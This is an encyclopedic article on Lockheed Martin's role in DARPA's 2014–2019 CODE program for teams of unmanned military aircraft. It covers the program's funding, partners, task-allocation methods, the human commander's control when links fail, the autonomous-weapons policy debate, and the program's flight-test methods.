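# Lockheed Martin in DARPA's CODE program

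## What CODE was and where Lockheed Martin came in

Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE) was a program run from 2014 to 2019 by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the research agency of the US Department of Defense. It aimed to develop software that would let unmanned aircraft already in military service work as a team under one human commander, even where an enemy was jamming their radio links and satellite navigation. Lockheed Martin, the American aerospace and defense company, led one of the two industrial teams that built and flew early versions of this software. In January 2018, DARPA announced that it had picked Raytheon, which led the other team, to finish the work.

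An unmanned aircraft is an aircraft with no one on board. Military writers also call it a UAS, UAV or drone. DARPA's *Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE)* (2015), an invitation to industry, extends the term to cruise missiles and decoys. A denied environment is an area where an enemy jams or blocks communications and satellite navigation, or defends the airspace. DARPA wanted the aircraft to find, track, identify and attack targets there that move often, on land and at sea, under established rules of engagement (the orders that set out when forces may fire).

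### The problem in 2015

According to DARPA's *Establishing the CODE for Unmanned Aircraft to Fly as Collaborative Teams* (2015), most of the military's unmanned aircraft needed constant control by a dedicated pilot and a sensor operator, plus a large number of analysts. All of these people worked through telemetry, the data sent by radio between the aircraft and the ground. Every extra aircraft therefore needed more staff and another steady radio link, which a jammer could cut.

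Before CODE, according to DARPA (2019), an aircraft that lost contact reverted to its last programmed mission. It could carry out those instructions but could not respond to targets or threats that had appeared since the mission was programmed.

DARPA listed several other problems in its invitation to industry. Missiles could not adapt when the situation changed, and drones could adapt only through their operators. Using traditional methods to make existing aircraft harder to shoot down would be expensive or impossible. Aircraft near the enemy relied on distant assets for navigation, targeting and communication, and made no use of other aircraft flying nearby.

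To solve this, DARPA wanted a software upgrade for aircraft the services already owned. A commander could then mix aircraft with different strengths instead of relying on a single expensive one that carried every sensor and weapon, and whose loss might wreck the mission. DARPA's budget request to Congress, *Advanced Aerospace Systems* (2016), described similar goals of spreading sensing, communication, precise navigation and attack across small aircraft, giving them more autonomy, and relying less on satellites.

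### One search, flown three ways

CODE's central term is collaborative autonomy, the ability of several unmanned aircraft to share data, divide tasks and coordinate actions among themselves under one person's supervision. It is easy to confuse with other kinds of unmanned flight, but an example shows the difference. Suppose a commander has four aircraft and wants to find a mobile missile launcher somewhere in a long valley.

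With remote piloting, each aircraft has a pilot on the ground who steers it and a sensor operator who points its camera, while analysts study the pictures. They talk to each other to decide who searches which part of the valley. If jamming cuts the links, the pilots can't steer, the analysts see nothing, and each aircraft reverts to its programmed route. The launcher may then drive across that route without anyone knowing.

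With enough software to fly itself, each aircraft can follow a search pattern over its quarter of the valley and cope with a faulty sensor without a pilot's help. This is useful, and DARPA paid for it under CODE too, but the aircraft are still carrying out four separate searches. If the enemy shoots one down, its quarter stays unsearched until a person notices the gap and sends another.

With collaborative autonomy, one person assigns the valley to the team. Software on the aircraft divides the area, and divides it again if an aircraft is lost. The aircraft can also make up for each other's weaknesses in ways DARPA listed in its invitation. An aircraft with a long-range sensor can locate a possible launcher and guide a less capable one close enough to look. Two aircraft can view the same object from different angles or with different kinds of sensor, which makes identification more reliable.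 Others can pass on messages or help a neighbor without satellite navigation find its position.

The mission commander has supervisory control, which means that the commander sets goals and approves or changes plans, while the machines work out the details and carry them out. In DARPA's early description, the aircraft would recommend team actions for the commander to approve or reject. In January 2015, DARPA's stated goal was for one person to command six or more aircraft at once. The agency's undated program page, *CODE*, gives no number and describes the goal as one commander directing every unmanned vehicle the mission requires.

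CODE aircraft were to operate under human supervision in denied environments, where contact with the supervisor could fail. DARPA therefore wanted software that tolerated low-bandwidth or broken links and aircraft that needed only minimal supervision. The clearest public account of what happened when the commander lost contact altogether comes from later tests at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, after Lockheed Martin's part had ended. According to Shephard Media's *CODE demos autonomy and collaboration*, the aircraft began under a supervising commander and, when communications degraded or failed, kept to the intent of the mission plan without live human direction. The software in DARPA's final demonstration at Yuma was Raytheon's, so these tests are weak evidence for how Lockheed Martin's version would have behaved.

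### An architecture open to other suppliers

The software also had to remain usable after any one contractor left, so DARPA asked for an open architecture. This is a software structure with published interfaces, which let engineers add or replace parts from different suppliers. For example, a company with a better method for tracking vehicles could supply that part without rebuilding the rest.

A working group within the program was responsible for defining this common framework, drawing on existing standards for military communications. DARPA's two objectives were to make outside modules easier to integrate and the program's results easier to transfer elsewhere. Even with a common framework, the program had two architectures by June 2016, one for each of the remaining teams. DARPA's *CODE Takes Next Steps toward More Sophisticated, Resilient, and Collaborative Unmanned Air* (2016) calls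 them "the two open architectures".

### Three phases and two tracks

DARPA planned CODE in three phases from the start, with contractor budgets of $14.3 million, $15 million and $25 million respectively, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA launches CODE program for UAVs to share information and work together* (2014). The research was to cover single-aircraft autonomy, team autonomy, the commander's interface and the open architecture.

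Phase 1 covered analysis, preliminary design and the most critical technologies, and it had two tracks. System integrators, on what DARPA called Track A, were responsible for combining algorithms, interface and aircraft hardware into one working system. Technology developers, on the other track, worked on individual pieces that an integrator might later adopt.

DARPA also sought ideas from companies and universities that had no CODE contract. It planned a meeting near Washington for the first week of March 2015, where selected inventors would each have ten minutes to present a technology to the integrators and five minutes for questions. An interested integrator could then invite the presenter to talk privately. DARPA told applicants that mature ideas, already tested in a relevant setting, were most likely to be included in the later phases.

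Lockheed Martin and Raytheon were integrators, and Leidos, another US defense contractor, probably was too. DARPA's list of its fiscal 2015 spending does not sort companies by track, but all three received more than $2 million each for CODE that year, and no other recipient got as much as $800,000. If Leidos was an integrator, the program went from three integrators to two and then to one.

Most of Phase 1 was design work and computer simulation. According to DARPA's budget request, in fiscal 2015 the program broke selected missions down into their component tasks, developed algorithms and a supervisory interface, and evaluated them in detailed simulations that ran faster than real time. The request describes all the contractors' work together, without separating out Lockheed Martin's share.

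Phase 2 covered detailed design and the first flights. Each team would add an initial set of team behaviors to its software, and DARPA planned flight tests with one or two real aircraft and several virtual aircraft, which are simulated aircraft that take part in the same test. The budget request called for the first software release to demonstrate basic functions in the air, such as formation flight, navigation without GPS and onboard mission planning, while the algorithms for merging sensor data and assigning tasks among aircraft ran in real-time simulation. A successful early flight would therefore have shown much more about the aircraft's ability to fly themselves than about their ability to collaborate.

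Full missions came in Phase 3. Under the plan DARPA described in June 2016, one person would command up to six real aircraft, along with simulated ones, as they searched for, identified and attacked targets against an active and unpredictable opponent. By the time Lockheed Martin began Phase 2, DARPA had said publicly that only one team would take part in Phase 3, so at most one of the two integrators would continue.

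### Lockheed Martin's part by date

Jean-Charles Ledé managed CODE for DARPA throughout Lockheed Martin's involvement, from the agency's Tactical Technology Office. He compared the aircraft to wolves, which hunt in packs "with minimal communication". The main dates are these:

- **April 2014.** DARPA briefs industry on 11 April, the date announced in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *U.S. military researchers ready to kick off program to enable unmanned aircraft* (2014). It publishes its call for proposals two weeks later, on 25 April.
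- **Fiscal 2015 (October 2014 to September 2015).** Lockheed Martin starts Phase 1 under an agreement with DARPA. Its task is to define the system's requirements and produce a preliminary design.
- **3 June 2016.** DARPA announces Phase 2 awards to Lockheed Martin and Raytheon. Lockheed Martin is now to mature its set of algorithms, with completion expected in May 2017, according to the Pentagon notice reprinted in ClearanceJobs' *Department of Defense Contracts Valued at $6.5 Million and Above* (2016).
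- **8 January 2018.** DARPA reports that both teams have flown in Phase 2 and that Raytheon will complete the software in Phase 3. The announcement is DARPA's *CODE Makes Headway on Collaborative Autonomy for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2018).

The available evidence suggests but does not prove that Lockheed Martin signed its agreement in late 2014 or the first weeks of 2015, around the start of Phase 1. SAM Daily's *Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE)* (2014) records that Leidos received its CODE contract on 25 November 2014, and by January 2015 DARPA was describing Phase 1 as under way, with integrators at work. Lockheed Martin's agreement also has a low serial number for that fiscal year, 0002.

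Published dates for Phase 2 conflict. In 2014, Military & Aerospace Electronics reported that Phase 2 would run from early to mid-2017, starting a year after Phase 1 was due to end. The magazine repeated those dates in *Lockheed Martin to tackle second phase of DARPA CODE project* (2016), which also reported the June 2016 award. The Pentagon's notice is the better guide. According to the notice, Lockheed Martin received Phase 2 money in June 2016 and was due to finish about eleven months later, so "early 2017" may be a slip for early 2016.

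CODE continued for another year after DARPA chose Raytheon. By March 2019, Ledé had moved to the Air Force Research Laboratory and Scott Wierzbanowski was managing the program. DARPA was preparing to hand it over to the Naval Air Systems Command, which buys and supports the Navy's aircraft.

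## The agreement, the money and the partners

CODE's system integrators and technology developers each had their own contract or agreement with the government. The integrators had the broader job, with goals that included demonstrating the value of collaborative autonomy in a tactical setting and moving it quickly into military service, according to DARPA's 2015 invitation to industry. A company could also take part as an integrator's subcontractor, paid from the integrator's award.

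The same company could be a developer in Phase 1 and a subcontractor in Phase 2. The government publishes many of its contracts, so integrators and developers are fairly easy to identify. Subcontractors are harder to trace, so the membership of Lockheed Martin's team is partly inferred.

### An agreement outside the ordinary rules

Lockheed Martin worked on CODE under agreement HR0011-15-9-0002, which the Pentagon calls an "Other Transaction for Prototype Project Agreement". Other Transaction agreements cover US government research or prototypes and fall outside the ordinary procurement rules, so the government and the company can negotiate many terms that a standard contract would fix in advance. DARPA's Tactical Technology Office, which ran CODE, listed these agreements separately from procurement contracts, grants and cooperative agreements in a 2016 call for research proposals.

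The agreement included a cost share, under which Lockheed Martin was to pay exactly one third of the project's cost. The Pentagon gave no reason for the figure, but it probably came from federal law. At the time, an agency could make a prototype agreement with a large, established defense contractor if parties outside the government paid at least a third of the cost. The main alternative was to give a significant role to a company that did little conventional defense business.

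Lockheed Martin Missiles and Fire Control, in Orlando, Florida, held the agreement. Raytheon's team also came from a missile business, Raytheon Missile Systems in Tucson, Arizona, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, Raytheon tackle DARPA project to enable cooperating UAVs* (2016). This fits DARPA's definition of unmanned aircraft, which included cruise missiles, but it doesn't show that either team planned to put its software on one.

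### The sums in the June 2016 notice

The best source on the money is the Pentagon's notice of 3 June 2016, which ClearanceJobs reprinted in full. DARPA added Phase 2 to the existing agreement as modification P00005, so there was no separate Phase 2 contract. The notice gives these estimates of what each side would contribute:

| | Government | Lockheed Martin | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | $4,346,896 | $2,173,448 | $6,520,344 |
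| Phase 2 | $7,397,174 | $3,698,587 | $11,095,761 |
| Both phases | $11,744,070 | $5,872,035 | $17,616,105 |

Phase 2 was about 70 percent larger than Phase 1. The work had moved from requirements and a preliminary design to algorithms that had to run on a real aircraft.

The table shows planned funding, and actual spending may have differed. When DARPA made the Phase 2 award, it obligated (legally committed to the agreement) only $3,250,000, or 44 percent of the government's share for that phase. Agencies often fund research in installments like this. The notice doesn't show how much of the remainder DARPA later released or how much Lockheed Martin eventually spent.

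When the award was announced, several outlets gave $7.4 million for Lockheed Martin's Phase 2 work, which is the government's share and leaves out the $3.7 million due from the company. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Keeps CODEing* put total investment in the program up to that point at $11.7 million, but that is only the government's share of Lockheed Martin's agreement over both phases. It omits Lockheed Martin's own money and everything DARPA paid to Raytheon and the other companies.

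The whole program was much bigger. In its February 2016 budget request, DARPA listed $19.0 million for CODE in fiscal 2015 and $28.5 million in fiscal 2016, and asked Congress for $29.0 million for fiscal 2017.

### What the other companies received

The amounts in the table below come from a list of DARPA's obligations for fiscal 2015, the main year of Phase 1. Washington Headquarters Services, which provides administrative support to the Pentagon, published the list. The table marks as developers the six companies that DARPA's *CODE Takes Next Steps* (2016) names as continuing into Phase 2.

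| Company | Role in Phase 1 | Obligated in fiscal 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin | Integrator | $3,946,896 |
| Leidos | Probably integrator | $2,887,391 |
| Raytheon | Integrator | $2,032,589 |
| Scientific Systems Company | Developer | $599,538 |
| Barnstorm Research | Probably developer | $547,436 |
| Soar Technology | Developer | $534,887 |
| Smart Information Flow Technologies | Developer | $520,978 |
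| KeyW | Unclear | $488,347 |
| TT Government Solutions (apparently Applied Communication Sciences) | Developer | $298,083 |
| Daniel H. Wagner Associates | Developer | $263,392 |
| SRI International | Developer | $209,762 |
| Ziva | Unclear | $200,000 |

Lockheed Martin's figure combines two entries, one of $3,826,896 and one of $120,000 under a separate budget heading for applied research. Another $1.3 million went to the contractor Schafer, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. The CODE entries total $13.8 million, and Lockheed Martin's share is a little over a quarter.

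These amounts can be less than the full value of each company's contract, because an obligation is counted in the year the government commits the money, and a contract can draw on several years. Lockheed Martin's fiscal 2015 total is exactly $400,000 below the government's share of its Phase 1 work. The gap is wider for Leidos, whose fiscal 2015 obligations covered only about two thirds of the $4,215,460 that SAM Daily gives as the full value of its contract. Raytheon's $2.0 million may be incomplete in the same way, so it is poor evidence that Raytheon had a smaller Phase 1 job than Lockheed Martin.

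Lockheed Martin and Raytheon, the two integrators, did similar work in Phase 1 but under different legal arrangements. Raytheon, Leidos and seven of the smaller companies held contracts from the Air Force Research Laboratory, numbered consecutively from FA8650-15-C-7506 to FA8650-15-C-7514. The letter C is the government's code for an ordinary contract. Lockheed Martin was the only company on the list whose CODE agreement DARPA handled itself, so there is no reason to assume that Raytheon also paid a third of its costs.

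### Was Leidos a third integrator?

Leidos was probably hired to develop more than a single component, and the best evidence is the size of its contract. The $4.2 million was within about 3 percent of what the government planned to pay Lockheed Martin for Phase 1, which covered most of a preliminary design for the whole system. Even the part of the Leidos contract that fell in fiscal 2015 was nearly five times the amount for Scientific Systems Company, the best funded of the six developers.

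No source states this outright, however. The Leidos award notice does not describe the work. In June 2016, Military & Aerospace Electronics mentioned Leidos alongside Lockheed Martin as a Phase 1 participant but did not give Leidos's role. Leidos was not among the eight companies DARPA named for Phase 2, and it is unclear why it did not continue.

### Raytheon's Phase 2 award

Military & Aerospace Electronics reported in July 2016 that DARPA did not specify the amount of Raytheon's Phase 2 contract. In 2014, DARPA had planned $15 million for all Phase 2 contractors. The government's $7.4 million for Lockheed Martin was almost exactly half of that, so Raytheon may have received roughly the same amount if the planned money was split evenly.

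This estimate is uncertain. The plan was two years old by then, and the $15 million may also have had to cover the developers. The Pentagon notice that listed Lockheed Martin's award covered awards of $6.5 million and above, and it did not include Raytheon's. Raytheon may have received less than $6.5 million, or the Pentagon may have announced its award on another day.

### Who worked with Lockheed Martin

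DARPA said Lockheed Martin and Raytheon had both added partners for Phase 2 from among the six developers. It gave each developer's home city but not the team it joined, and described their Phase 1 work only as "supporting technologies for CODE".

The best clue is in the Pentagon notice, which breaks down Lockheed Martin's Phase 2 work by place:

| Place | Share of work | Likely performer |
|---|---|---|
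| Orlando, Florida | 55% | Lockheed Martin |
| Cherry Hill, New Jersey | 20% | Lockheed Martin |
| Fort Worth, Texas | 14% | Lockheed Martin |
| Minneapolis, Minnesota | 4% | Smart Information Flow Technologies |
| Ann Arbor, Michigan | 3% | Soar Technology |
| Exton, Pennsylvania | 2% | Unknown |
| Pittsburgh, Pennsylvania | 1% | Unknown |
| Philadelphia, Pennsylvania | 1% | Unknown |

The Lockheed Martin missile business that held the agreement was based in Orlando. The company also had a research group, Advanced Technology Laboratories, in Cherry Hill, and its military aircraft business in Fort Worth. These places account for 89 percent of the work, so Lockheed Martin appears to have done most of it with its own staff.

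The names beside Minneapolis and Ann Arbor are inferences, based on Smart Information Flow Technologies and Soar Technology being the only developers on DARPA's list from those cities. Lockheed Martin is unlikely to have placed CODE work in both cities and given it to other companies.

If the percentages refer to the full $11.1 million cost of Phase 2, Minneapolis would account for about $440,000 and Ann Arbor for about $330,000. These sums would also be plausible for continuing the companies' work, since each had received a little over $500,000 from the government in fiscal 2015. But the Pentagon named no subcontractors, and both cities have other organizations that could do such research, including the University of Michigan in Ann Arbor.

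Exton, Pittsburgh and Philadelphia match none of the six developers. On the same assumption, each percentage point is worth about $110,000, enough for a small piece of software or a study. Lockheed Martin may have had a few of its own people in those places, hired a university or specialist supplier, or recruited a newcomer at DARPA's March 2015 meeting with outside inventors.

The other four developers came from places that do not appear in the notice:

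- Daniel H. Wagner Associates, from Hampton, Virginia
- Scientific Systems Company, from Woburn, Massachusetts
- SRI International, from Menlo Park, California
- Applied Communication Sciences, from Basking Ridge, New Jersey

The notice is weak evidence that these four worked only for Raytheon. It covers work under Lockheed Martin's agreement, and the developers had contracts of their own. If the government extended one of those contracts into Phase 2, it could pay the developer directly for software that Lockheed Martin then used, and the developer's city would not appear among Lockheed Martin's work sites. The notice also reflects plans at the time of the award, and Lockheed Martin could have added partners later in the phase.

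A developer may also have worked with both teams, since DARPA wrote that the six would "collaborate in various ways with the two prime contractors". Smart Information Flow Technologies or Soar Technology, for example, could have worked for Raytheon even if it was also on Lockheed Martin's team.

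## The software and the human commander

After the preliminary design of Phase 1, Lockheed Martin's task in Phase 2 was to mature the "algorithm suite required to enable new services", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's summary of the Pentagon's announcement. "Services" here probably means functions that one piece of software provides to others, such as planning a route.

The descriptions of the two phases don't name any algorithms. The best evidence of how the software might have divided tasks and what the commander saw comes from DARPA accounts that describe both teams together and from other Lockheed Martin research on the same problem.

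### Behaviors and standards

In June 2016, Ledé said the program had selected about 20 autonomous behaviors "between the two teams". These are things the aircraft can do without step-by-step orders. DARPA did not publish the list, and Ledé's wording leaves it unclear whether the teams shared one set of 20 or had 20 combined. According to the same announcement, the aircraft would do things such as negotiate assignments, coordinate their radio traffic, and recruit other CODE-equipped aircraft from nearby friendly forces if the team suffered losses or met an unexpected threat.

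The teams were to build only some of these behaviors in Phase 2. DARPA said their open architectures drew on four emerging military standards:

- **Future Airborne Capability Environment (FACE)**, used by the Army and Navy, sets rules for writing aircraft software so that the same program can run on different aircraft.
- **Unmanned Control Segment (UCS)**, also used by the Army and Navy, gives a common structure to the software in control stations for unmanned vehicles.
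- **Open Mission Systems (OMS)**, used by the Air Force, defines common connections between an aircraft's mission software and equipment such as sensors and radios.
- **Common Mission Command and Control (CMCC)**, also used by the Air Force, covers the stations from which people direct missions.

There were two architectures and two pairs of standards, so one team may have used the Army and Navy pair and the other the Air Force pair. DARPA did not confirm this or say which standards Lockheed Martin used. Recent slides from the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center list the B-21 bomber and the F-22 fighter among the platforms adopting OMS.

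### How a team can divide its work

Lockheed Martin had worked on this problem long before CODE. In July 2005 it applied for a patent, granted in 2008, on software for planning and controlling a team of unmanned vehicles. The process that Appleby, Franke and colleagues (2008), in *Collaborative system for a team of unmanned vehicles*, describe runs roughly as follows:

1. The commander gives the system objectives and constraints, such as an area to search, permitted flight corridors, authorized targets and the aircraft available.
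2. Planning software on one aircraft breaks the mission into tasks and works out what each task requires.
3. Collaboration software assigns roles and sends each aircraft its task.
4. Each aircraft plans its own task, including its route, sensor use, communications and any use of weapons.
5. The lead aircraft combines these plans, removes conflicts between them, and sends the full mission plan to the whole team and the commander.
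6. The commander approves the plan and the team carries it out. The inventors call approval typical but not strictly necessary.

When communications are poor, the lead aircraft can send short task descriptions and leave the detailed planning to its teammates. Every aircraft still receives the full plan at the end, so it can recognize when something it discovers will affect another aircraft. If its sensor fails, for example, it can tell that a teammate must cover the gap.

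The patent also describes what happens when a plan stops working. The affected aircraft first tries to replan its own task. If it can't, the team tries to reallocate the task, and if that fails, the software replans the whole mission. The system alerts the commander and waits for instructions only when no team plan works. This order suits a denied environment because the team can fix small problems without contacting the ground.

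Lockheed Martin researchers were also studying how to allocate work by auction while CODE was under way. *Resilient C2 in the A2/AD Environment* (Hofmann, Guo and colleagues, 2016) describes a method, CLUS-STAR, for dividing the work of the main air operations center among other command posts when an enemy threatens the links to it. The posts compete in an auction for jobs such as planning a strike or controlling air support. The method matches jobs to each post's staff, tools and radio links, and it can break an earlier commitment if a more urgent job comes up.

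The researchers modeled unreliable links as switching between good and bad states. The chance of a good link depended on the distance between the two posts and on their distance from trouble spots, and a message got through only when both conditions were favorable. The sender kept trying until it succeeded or ran out of time. The team compared six levels of communication, from perfect links to about 95 percent loss. As the links got worse, the auction gained an advantage over a central planner, which depends more heavily on messages getting through.

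Neither the patent nor the slides mention CODE, and no known public document shows that Lockheed Martin used either method in the program. The patent application is nine years older than CODE. The slides credit the company's own research budget and the Office of Naval Research for the auction method and apply it to command posts, although the researchers thought it would be easy to adapt to other problems. The closest connection to CODE is that the slides came from Lockheed Martin's laboratory in Cherry Hill, one of the planned sites for the company's Phase 2 work. The two documents are good evidence of what Lockheed Martin knew about dividing work, but weak evidence of which methods it used in CODE flights.

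### An invented example of an auction

In this invented example, which is much simpler than a real system, aircraft A, B and C must search three areas that each take 20 minutes to search. Each aircraft bids the number of minutes it would need to fly to an area and finish searching it, and the lowest bid wins.

| | North | Middle | South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft A | **24** | 32 | 40 |
| Aircraft B | 31 | **25** | 33 |
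| Aircraft C | 42 | 34 | **26** |

A wins the north, B the middle and C the south, so the whole search should take 26 minutes. B reaches its area after 5 minutes and crashes at minute 10, with a quarter of the area searched and 15 minutes of work left.

When B's regular messages stop, A and C hold a new auction for the rest of the middle. A will finish the north at minute 24 and needs 6 minutes to fly across, so it bids 45 (24 + 6 + 15). C will finish the south at minute 26 and needs 8 minutes, so it bids 49. A wins, and the search ends at minute 45. The search would end at about minute 42 if the software first cut the remaining area in half and A and C took one half each.

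Jamming makes this harder, because A and C can't tell from silence alone whether B has crashed or only lost its radio link. The middle goes unsearched if they wait too long, but they may search ground that B is still covering if they act too soon. If A and C also lose contact with each other, each may act as the only bidder, and both may fly to the middle. Hofmann and colleagues list "bidding proxies" as a way to bridge temporary disconnections. These are presumably stand-ins that bid for a participant whose link is down.

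### Giving orders by drawing and speaking

CODE's human-system interface had to let one commander monitor and direct the whole team of aircraft using screens, speech and drawing tools. In an example from DARPA's June 2016 announcement, the commander circles several aircraft on the display and says "This is Group 1", then circles part of the map and says "Group 1 search this area."

The software forms a sub-team from the circled aircraft, divides the search among them, and reassigns their previous tasks to the rest of the team. A commander using separate controls for each aircraft would have to work out these changes and enter them one at a time.

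The new search may interfere with other tasks. If Group 1 had been watching a road, for instance, the remaining aircraft might be able to watch only part of it. DARPA's researchers therefore studied how to display the new plan along with its possible effects on other mission objectives. The software would either carry out the plan at once or wait for approval, depending on rules set before the mission.

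It is unclear who built this prototype. DARPA called it "CODE's prototype" and released a video of it without naming a company. Smart Information Flow Technologies and Soar Technology, the two developers that probably worked with Lockheed Martin, both had experience with interfaces for directing unmanned vehicles, so either could have contributed. But Raytheon's team could also have built it, or DARPA could have been describing features that both teams shared. The prototype is therefore only a rough guide to what Lockheed Martin's test commander saw on screen.

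### Three kinds of control when the link fails

A commander can control a team by approving each plan, by watching the team and stopping a plan when necessary, or by setting rules in advance. The prototype's design allowed all three, since the commander could also change the aircraft's actions in real time.

The differences matter most when the link fails. Suppose a commander approves a search of a valley and then loses contact with the aircraft. Ten minutes later, one of them detects a vehicle that is not in the plan. The software has to determine whether that aircraft may leave its search area for a closer look and, if it is armed, whether it may attack.

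If the commander must approve each plan, the team can continue its search after losing contact, because that plan is already approved. A detour to examine the vehicle would be a new plan that nobody can approve, so the vehicle may drive away before contact returns. The team also can't attack, which makes this the safest arrangement if the vehicle is a school bus. But the team loses much of its ability to adapt, which was a large part of the reason for CODE.

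When the commander has a veto, the aircraft sends a message that it will investigate or attack unless the commander objects. If the link is down, the message never arrives, and the software can't distinguish consent from a lost connection. If the aircraft goes ahead without a reply, the commander loses control when the enemy starts jamming. If it waits for a reply, the result is the same as requiring approval. A veto therefore also needs a rule, written in advance, for what the aircraft does when the link is down.

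The commander could set rules in advance, such as permitting the aircraft to inspect any new vehicle but forbidding an attack without permission. The aircraft could then follow the vehicle and report it later. A much riskier rule would permit an attack on any missile launcher of a certain type found in a particular valley before noon. Both rules work without a communications link, but the second requires the software to tell a launcher from a fuel truck and the commander to foresee circumstances that might make an attack wrong, such as civilians arriving nearby.

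Lockheed Martin's 2005 patent application, by Appleby and colleagues, describes a system that uses different kinds of control for different actions. In one example, the system changes its plan, informs the commander and starts carrying out the new plan without waiting for an answer. In another, the best response to a new threat is to attack it, so the system asks the commander for permission to release a weapon, which the rules of engagement may require. The inventors do not describe what happens if the request gets no reply.

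DARPA's public descriptions of CODE from the period also do not specify whether an attack always required a new human decision, or what authority the aircraft kept after losing contact.

### Was CODE a step toward autonomous weapons?

In *Nature* in May 2015, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, named CODE as one of two DARPA programs that foreshadowed the use of lethal autonomous weapons. The other, Fast Lightweight Autonomy, was developing small rotorcraft that could fly quickly through cities and buildings without a pilot's help.

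Russell argued that much of the technology for such weapons already existed. According to eeNews Europe's *AI expert say no to autonomous killer robots*, his example was a machine that combined self-driving car technology with the tactical skill of DeepMind's game-playing software. CODE seemed to offer a military use for this kind of combination. The World Economic Forum's *Robots in war* (2016) repeated the argument and described CODE as a plan for teams of aircraft that could carry out every step of a strike when jamming prevented contact with a commander.

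In a later essay, *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* in Issues in Science and Technology, Russell uses a chess program to explain what autonomy means in this argument. People write the program and start it, but the program chooses the moves, including which enemy pieces to take. By this standard, a weapon is autonomous if its software picks the targets, even if a human commander launches the mission.

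The reply to Russell's concern is that DARPA designed CODE around a human supervisor, who would approve or reject team actions, and that any attack would follow rules of engagement. This is a good answer while the communications link works, but much less convincing when it fails, because such rules don't necessarily require a person to choose each target. Tests conducted after Lockheed Martin had left the program gave Russell's concern some support. DARPA (2018) reported that aircraft standing in for strike aircraft engaged newly appeared targets while communications were denied.

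The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, offers a stronger reply. It dates from November 2012, so it already applied when CODE began. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, the directive distinguishes weapons by the operator's role in choosing targets:

- A **semi-autonomous** weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.
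- An **operator-supervised autonomous** weapon can select and attack targets itself, but an operator can intervene to stop it.
- An **autonomous** weapon can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The operator-supervised kind is a subset of this category.

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), the version in force during CODE, also covered lost communications. A semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned aircraft that lost its link had to be unable to attack any target that an authorized person had not already selected. Under this rule, an armed, semi-autonomous CODE aircraft could have followed the unexpected vehicle in the valley but could not have attacked it on its own.

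There are two ways around this protection. A commander can select a group of targets before the link fails, and the software may then have to judge whether a new vehicle belongs to the group. The Pentagon can also develop a weapon in the autonomous category, which generally requires additional approval from senior officials before development and again before use in the field. When the department updated the directive in January 2023, a Pentagon official told Breaking Defense that the policy "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system."

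In February 2021, an Army colonel working on defenses against drones said that existing policy required a person to authorize an engagement at some point. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, says the colonel was wrong. The directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which can include judgment exercised well before a weapon fires. Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that neither version of the directive makes clear what level is appropriate or who decides.

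The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, issued on 5 June 2026, ordered another update to the policy within 90 days, by early September. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending, and the January 2023 version appears to be the latest published text.

The directive excludes unarmed unmanned aircraft, but in a collaborative team an unarmed scout might choose a target and pass it to an armed teammate. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues that, in the revision, the Pentagon should treat software that directs weapons as an autonomous weapon in its own right if it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This change would matter a great deal for software like CODE, because the directive would cover the team's software even when it ran on the unarmed scout.

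## Simulation, flight tests and the choice of Raytheon

Both teams ran their software in simulation before they flew it. In June 2016, Ledé said Phase 1 had "successfully demonstrated, in simulation, the potential value of collaborative autonomy". DARPA published no figures with this statement, such as how many more targets the same aircraft found by collaborating than by searching separately. No simulation figures for Lockheed Martin alone are public.

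The agency's budget documents give more detail, though again for the whole program. According to DARPA's *PE 0603286E* (2017), in fiscal 2016 the program began selecting algorithms for the abilities below. This is the closest thing to a public list of CODE's 20 or so behaviors:

- navigating as a team without GPS
- flying in formation
- reaching a moving target at the same moment from several directions
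- reassigning targets by priority after the team loses aircraft
- coordinating a search that uses different types of sensor
- relaying messages for one another
- tracking and identifying targets
- sharing data and dividing tasks through very short messages

That same year, the program ran its first collaboration algorithms in real-time simulation, including merging sensor data over low-bandwidth links. This is a harder test than a simulation that can pause while the software plans, but the result still depends on how accurately the engineers modeled the radios, sensors and enemy.

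### Real and virtual aircraft in one test

Flying a full group of real aircraft against real jammers would have been expensive and risky, so the teams flew a few real aircraft alongside virtual ones. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) developed the White Force Network, which connected them. *The DARPA CODE White Force Network* (Scheidt, Lutz and Sturim, 2017) explains how it worked. Sturim led flight testing for CODE, and Lutz worked at APL.

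The virtual aircraft ran the actual CODE software on computers on the ground. Another program simulated trucks, tanks and jammers. On each real aircraft, test software handled everything that went into or out of the CODE software, including radio messages, navigation data and commands to the autopilot, and could change or delete any of it.

To imitate jamming without having to transmit a real jamming signal, the system calculated the range of a simulated jammer. When an aircraft came within that range, the test software deleted incoming messages before the CODE software could process them.

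Imitating the loss of GPS was harder, because flying an aircraft without an accurate position is dangerous. The test software gave the CODE software a position that drifted from the true one, while the autopilot kept the correct position. Suppose the false position is 200 meters too far east, and the CODE software sends the aircraft to a point on the map. Under real jamming, the aircraft would end up 200 meters west of that point. The autopilot would fly exactly to the point and hide the error, so the test software moves the destination 200 meters west. If the CODE software has detected the drift and allowed for it, the aircraft arrives in the right place.

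A test like this can show whether the software divides a search again when another aircraft stops communicating, or copes with a false position. It doesn't test how a real radio or GPS receiver performs near a real jammer, and the virtual aircraft can't reveal faults in engines, antennas or cameras.

Safety equipment also limited what the software could do. A switch on each real aircraft disconnected the CODE equipment if the ground pilot's radio link failed for longer than a set time, so the software couldn't keep control of an aircraft that had lost contact, even though it was meant for that situation. A separate computer passed on only permitted commands.

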